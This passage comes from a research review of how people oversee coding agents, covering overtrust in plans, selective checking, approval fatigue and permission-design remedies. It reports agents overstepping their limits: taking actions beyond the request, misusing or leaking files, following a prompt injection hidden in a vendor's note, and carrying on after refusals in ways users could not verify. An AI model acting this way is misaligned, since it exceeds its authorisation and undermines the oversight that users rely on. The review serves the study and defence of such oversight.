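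The equivalent question for the password reset might be "What does this plan assume about how the shop sends email?" It could prompt the developer to think of the existing service even if the plan never mentions it. But coding plans may be harder to question than writing plans, and the effect may not last. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a 2021 experiment with 199 people in which similar interventions reduced overreliance but didn't eliminate it. It also warns that experienced reviewers may learn to type meaningless answers.

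People aren't necessarily more cautious with code they know less well. *The Vibe Paradox* (2026) found that people who used an agent on the code they knew least reported higher trust in AI. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, beginners fixed 17 percent of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39 percent and advanced programmers 57 percent. But the experiment included only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, and Kaufman and colleagues found no link between experience and accuracy.

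Using agents may also leave people less familiar with their own projects. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) cites an experiment by Balepur and colleagues in which coding agents helped people complete an initial task but reduced their understanding of the code. Most of the advantage disappeared when participants later had to extend the code without the agent. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) proposes that people regularly do some of the work without AI to keep their skills. *Vibe-GUIDE* (2026) instead offers a graph of how the agent's changes affect the rest of the codebase. Neither idea has the experimental support that the questions about assumptions have.

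Reviewers miss some errors because their checks can't expose them. In *Looks Fine to Me*, researchers told participants after three tasks how their solutions had performed. Participants then fixed 51 percent of silent defects, up from 28 percent. They were no more likely to do extra checks, but they chose better ones, aiming a check at a particular requirement in 63 percent of cases, up from 50 percent. They recognized the defect in 54 percent of cases, up from 31 percent.

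Feedback is a plausible explanation for the improvement, because one participant said that failing a task made them suspect a trap. But every participant received feedback, so the improvement could also come from practice.

Reviewers could also start by looking for an example that would break the code. When Kaufman and colleagues asked 10 programmers to think aloud, participants mostly used such examples to confirm an error they already suspected. A reviewer who suspects nothing can still ask what result a wrong version would give. For the mail library, the developer could send a reset email and look for it in the existing service's delivery records. If the email arrives but isn't in the records, the agent has used another route.

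Despite the warning that the checks covered only basic functionality, some participants relied on them. One said that "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct." Dhanorkar and colleagues also interviewed developers who reviewed test results instead of code. Several recognized that this was only as safe as the tests.

A visible failure may make people more careful for a short time. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a failed check, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. This is weak evidence, because those 11 cases came from only six people. Overall, participants did about equally well before and after seeing a visible failure.

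*Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) argues that agents should give people something better suited to the task than a test result. This could be the page itself for a web page, or a summary of how the program handled missing values for a program that processes data. The shop's developer could get a list of every outside service that the new feature contacts. If the list came from the code and not from the agent's description of its work, it would reveal the second mail system.

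Mitchell and colleagues also propose planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether reviewers catch them. This would let an organization measure overtrust in real work, where it normally doesn't know the correct answer. The organization would have to remove any planted errors that reviewers missed, and the results would depend on whether the planted errors resemble real ones. Employers could also use the results to monitor staff, and Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge this risk.

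### When it makes sense to check less

Reviewers often can't examine everything an agent does. The operator in *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* couldn't realistically review all the source code. Of the 21 experienced users surveyed for *Hedwig* (2026), 13 worried about subtle bugs that pass review, but 11 wanted to check in only at key milestones. A simple calculation shows when selective checking is a good use of time.

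Suppose, hypothetically, that one change in 20 has a serious defect, a check would reveal it half the time, and a missed defect would add four hours to the developer's work. The check saves an average of 0.05 × 0.5 × 240 = 6 minutes, so it is worth doing if it takes two minutes but not if it takes 20. This calculation shows why it can be reasonable to read every line of a change to the payment system but only glance at a new logo.

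It also shows why many of the checks in *Looks Fine to Me* had little value, since a check that can't reveal a defect doesn't help, however serious the defect is.

Selective checking fails when people misjudge these quantities. They may underestimate how often the agent is wrong because it has done well so far. An interviewee told Dissanayake and colleagues, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Past success is evidence of reliability, but it is weaker than it feels, because an agent that made a serious error in 14 percent of its changes would still produce 20 in a row without one about one time in 20. Developers also count changes as successes when they fail to notice the defects in them.

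People may also misjudge how much harm a missed defect could do. The password reset looks routine, so a quick test seems sufficient. The developer may not realize that a second mail system could hide failed deliveries until customers complain that they can't log in.

Reviewers may also overestimate what a check can reveal. A developer who has tested the reset three times may feel that a fourth test would be excessive, even though the first three confirmed only that the email arrives. Searching the diff for newly added libraries would take a few seconds and probably reveal the problem.

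## Repeated approval requests and declining attention

A coding agent asks for permission before certain actions, such as running a command or editing a file, unless the developer has given it more freedom. These requests give the developer another chance to catch the new mail library. The plan for the password reset reads only "Send the reset email", but the request to install the library normally includes its name. However, this may be the fortieth request of the afternoon, and people tend to read requests less carefully the more of them they see. Researchers call this decline approval fatigue.

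### How approving an action differs from approving a plan

An agent usually presents a plan once, near the start of a task and in ordinary language, but it requests approval for single actions throughout the work. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, for example by deleting or leaking them. In 80 of the reports, one cause was that the user had let the agent act without asking, which the researchers attribute to the hundreds of requests a session can otherwise produce. In 31 reports, some of them among those 80, the approval request didn't give the user enough information. Such reports are good evidence of what can go wrong but not of how often it does, because people rarely post about sessions that went well.

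Requests also tend to show a command rather than its effect. In one of Zhong's examples, a user asked Codex to replace a word in a file. The approval request contained a dense line of code that checked whether the file existed, made the replacement and searched for both words. A short command can be just as hard to judge, because a request to run a setup script looks routine but approving it allows whatever code the script contains. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a review of these designs, finds that plans and previews of file changes give people the most information, while most approval requests in current products show a raw command on one line.

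The user's goal is usually missing from the request too. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the summary totals. Instructions hidden in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into report.csv, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient and the file name both look fine, so the user can recognize the problem only by knowing how the agent made the file.

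### The experiment with a planted command

Anthropic reports that users approve 97 percent of permission requests in Claude Code but reject 39 percent of plans. The company takes the high approval rate as a sign that many people approve requests by reflex.

It also reports an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, who took part in a coding study in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior. Partway through each session, one permission request displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving the request did no damage.

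Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused the dangerous command. Testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but about 5 percent of those that came after 50 or more other requests. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer whose files are at risk. Some may have noticed the command and approved it anyway because nothing in the test environment seemed worth protecting. Anthropic doesn't report whether it asked them about this afterwards, or how often they refused safe commands.

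Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline from 17 to 5 percent is between different groups of people. Anthropic doesn't say whether the command appeared at a random point or how many testers got past 50 requests. If those who did were mostly the fastest clickers, they might also have missed the command if it had appeared earlier.

The company published these results to support making the automated check the default in Claude Code, so it had an interest in showing that manual approval works badly. Even so, these testers detected only 13.6 percent of clearly dangerous commands overall, which is strong evidence that their approvals offered little protection.

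### Why the approval rate isn't enough

The 97 percent figure is much weaker evidence than the experiment because an approval rate doesn't show which requests were refused. If 1 percent of requests are harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99 percent, so a developer who approves 97 percent is refusing more than necessary. Out of 1,000 requests, this developer refuses 30, which could include all ten harmful requests or none of them.

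Changes in the approval rate are also ambiguous. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier rate of 93 percent for Claude Code. The rise to 97 percent could mean that people have become less careful, or that the agent now proposes fewer actions worth refusing.

The rate also leaves out requests that users have switched off. Anthropic reports that 62 percent of users have at some point bypassed permissions or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands, and that 25 percent of interactive sessions start in bypass mode. The rate may therefore underrepresent people who are tired of requests.

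Researchers can measure attention by planting harmful requests among safe ones, as they do with errors in code. Placing the harmful requests at random points would show whether people catch fewer of them as a session goes on. Researchers can also record how long people take to respond and whether they open the files involved, but these measures are less conclusive because an experienced developer can recognize a safe command in a second.

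In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from coding agents in GitHub projects during 2025. Between the first and last tenths of these people's reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9 to 42.4 percent, while the average number of comments on specific lines, a measure of effort, fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. The approval rate for pull requests written by people fell over the same months, so the reviewers probably hadn't become more lenient in general.

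This suggests declining attention, but better code could produce the same pattern, because a reviewer who finds fewer problems has less to comment on. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not directly measure whether the agents' code improved. The median time from a pull request's opening to its review also rose, from 3.9 hours in the early half of people's reviews to 13.5 hours in the late half. That includes time in the queue, so it doesn't measure how long anyone spent reading.

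Reviewing a pull request is also a bigger and rarer decision than approving a command. Anthropic's experiment is better evidence of inattention because the right answer was known. The study is useful mainly because it covers months of real work.

### Careful code review and careless approval

Developers who read code carefully may not read permission requests carefully. Wu and colleagues asked the same 203 developers about both, and 64 percent said they often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. By type of action, the share ranged from 21 percent for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36 percent for using the internet or connected tools.

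Even among developers who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61 percent often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67 percent of the others. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but the sample was too small to rule out a moderate one.

The measure is crude because it treats a developer who approves every web search but reads every deletion the same as one who approves everything. Some of these approvals are also sensible, for instance if the agent works in an isolated copy of the project. But the 65 developers who worked on safety-critical systems approved six of the seven types of action without close review more often than other developers did, which is hard to explain as a sensible choice of what to review.

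Among developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a concerning practice involving agents, 70 percent often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43 percent of those who reported knowing of none. The association remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long respondents had used agents. Heavier use could otherwise have explained it, since people who use agents more may both hear about more incidents and approve more actions.

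Developers who inspected diffs were an exception. They less often approved four sensitive types of action, including destructive commands and changes to production settings, without examining them. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check. It's also possible that cautious people are more likely both to inspect diffs and to examine sensitive actions before approving them.

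### Habit, hurry and trust

Salerno and colleagues asked people why they approve requests. They interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026, then surveyed 115 others, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions.

| How respondents said they handle requests | Share |
|---|---|
| Read them carefully | 47.7% |
| Skim them | 33.6% |
| Check the file that the request names | 31.8% |
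| Approve by default | 20.6% |
| Have become less careful over time | 33.6% |

Several interviewees described approving requests out of habit. One had worried about permissions at first, but the requests kept looking alike, and "after that, I stopped caring". Others wanted to work quickly. One said that reviewing everything defeats the purpose of a fast tool because "every 10 seconds I have to click something", and another often approved requests without much thought when rushing to deliver something.

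Some interviewees also paid less attention out of trust, after an agent had performed well several times or when it ran in a controlled environment that limited the damage it could do. In the survey, 76.6 percent said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6 percent at unexpected ones.

These explanations have different consequences for tools that learn from past approvals. If a developer approves 20 installations because the libraries were all suitable, a tool could reasonably stop asking about similar ones. If the developer approved them just to get back to work, the tool would be learning from approvals given without much thought. Salerno and colleagues therefore warn against treating repeated approval as a preference.

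All of this is self-reported. Respondents said they look closely at risky requests, which fits poorly with the testers' results, although the testers had less at stake. The interviews help identify possible reasons, but they don't show how much of the 97 percent comes from habit, hurry or justified trust.

### Requests that explain the consequence

One remedy is to give people better information. Hossain and colleagues assigned 80 volunteers to four versions of an approval request, 20 to each. Each person made 12 decisions in tasks such as handling email and buying supplies. Half of the requests were for actions that would have broken the user's instructions.

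| What the request showed | Harmful requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

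In the invoice example, the last version showed that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows and that the action would send it to the auditor. It also showed the user's original instruction, but left the person to judge whether the action violated it.

Most of the improvement came from adding information. Stating the consequence may have helped further, but this is uncertain. The adjusted estimate was a reduction of 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, with a 95 percent credible interval from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. For violations that depended on several linked steps, people approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with either version.

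The experiment didn't test approval fatigue. Half of the requests were harmful and participants made only 12 decisions, so they had good reason to stay alert and little time to get tired. The fuller requests also took about twice as long as the short description. At 33 seconds each, 100 requests would take 55 minutes, and few developers would keep that up. Better explanations are therefore most practical when there are few requests.

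A product would also have to work out the consequences correctly. In a separate test without participants, the researchers' monitoring software flagged 107 of 120 violations. If it missed one, the person would see a request that looked complete but left out the important fact.

### Fewer requests

Tools can make fewer requests by letting people give lasting permission, but that permission is often too broad, since "always allow" may cover everything a tool can do. In *Options, Not Clicks*, Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026) tested narrower permissions. When an agent asks to search a folder for prices, the user can allow searches in that folder only. If the agent later tries to search the user's whole home directory, it has to ask again.

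Sixteen people used this system and an ordinary one on different tasks. They gave lasting permission in 46.3 percent of decisions when they could limit its scope, compared with 13.3 percent when it covered the whole tool. The narrower permissions let 41.9 percent of the agent's actions go ahead without a new request. Fifteen of the 16 participants preferred this system.

This is good evidence that people will use limited permissions when a tool offers them. But the published comparison covers what participants chose and how they rated the two systems, not how many harmful requests they refused. The system depends on people noticing when the agent asks to exceed the limit, and only three of the 16 participants had said beforehand that they read requests carefully.

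A larger experiment suggests that asking less often isn't enough. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved each action separately. A second group set rules first, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. In a third group, a model reviewed the actions.

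The rules reduced the average number of requests from 18.0 to 10.9, but people who used them blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than those who approved each action (95 percent confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most of the decisions later. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead, a person had approved 133 at the time.

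The two designs differed in several ways, so Yan can't say why the group with rules did worse. Perhaps setting the rules made people feel that the agent was already under control. Reading fewer requests didn't make them more careful with the ones that remained.

### Comparing the remedies

The mail library could get past each remedy for a different reason.

| Remedy | What it improves | How the library could still get through |
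|---|---|---|
| Fewer requests | Leaves more time for each one | The developer has already allowed installations in the project |
| Better-explained requests | Connects the action to earlier steps and instructions | The developer never told the agent to use the existing service |
| Approval of a whole plan | Shows the goal and replaces many small decisions | The plan says only "Send the reset email" |

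None of these studies compares all three, so there is no direct evidence on which catches the most problems. One advantage of approving a plan is that the developer can still question the approach. Refusing a single action is a poor way to do that, because the agent may take it as an objection to that action alone. If the shop's developer refuses the mail library without comment, for example, the agent may choose another library. One person interviewed by Salerno and colleagues refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking but carried on with the work. The interviewee couldn't tell whether Codex was still respecting those refusals.

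But approving a plan doesn't make every later action safe. The agent may not follow the plan, and people can trust a plan that doesn't work, as most participants did in the currency task in He and colleagues' study.

Zhong and colleagues propose having users do more of their review at the end of a task. Their system keeps the agent's file changes separate from the real files until the user accepts them. It asks in advance about sensitive access that can't be undone, such as reading a private key. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded about as often as before, with fewer interruptions. Users can check a list of what a command did instead of guessing what it will do, but they still have to read the list, and the system can't take back an email the agent has already sent.

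A combination seems most promising for the password reset. The developer could approve a plan that names the mail service, then let the agent edit files and run tests inside the project without asking. The agent would still have to stop before adding a library or contacting a new outside service, and explain how this differs from the plan. The developer would have far fewer requests to read but would still get the one about the mail library.
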